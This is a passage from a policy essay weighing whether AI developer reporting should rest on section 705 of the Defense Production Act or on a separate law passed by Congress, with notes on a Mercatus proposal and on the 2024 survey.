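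A Mercatus Center proposal by Mehra would limit AI orders to specific threats and defense needs, which would prevent a president from using the Act as a general AI law. But the government often needs information to identify a threat. If a developer's own tests are the first sign that a model can help make a biological weapon, officials cannot describe that threat before they ask for the results.

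### A separate law for AI reporting

Congress could instead pass a law that requires AI developers to report to the government, without relying on the Defense Production Act. Officials would then have the information before an emergency, and presidents would have no reason to stretch a law about industrial capacity to cover safety tests.

Such a law could keep the useful parts of the 2024 proposal, including advance notice of large training runs, and let the Commerce Department update the thresholds through public rules. It could also require the department to publish how many companies had reported, which the government never did for the 2024 survey. The reporting requirement would continue if the Defense Production Act lapsed, and a new president could not end it on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's.

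The main difficulty with an AI reporting law is getting it through Congress, which has enacted few AI laws. A president worried about a dangerous model cannot wait indefinitely for Congress to act, which is a fair argument for keeping section 705 broad enough to use in the meantime. If Congress narrowed that section first and never passed a reporting law, the government would have less power to learn about dangerous models than it had in 2024.
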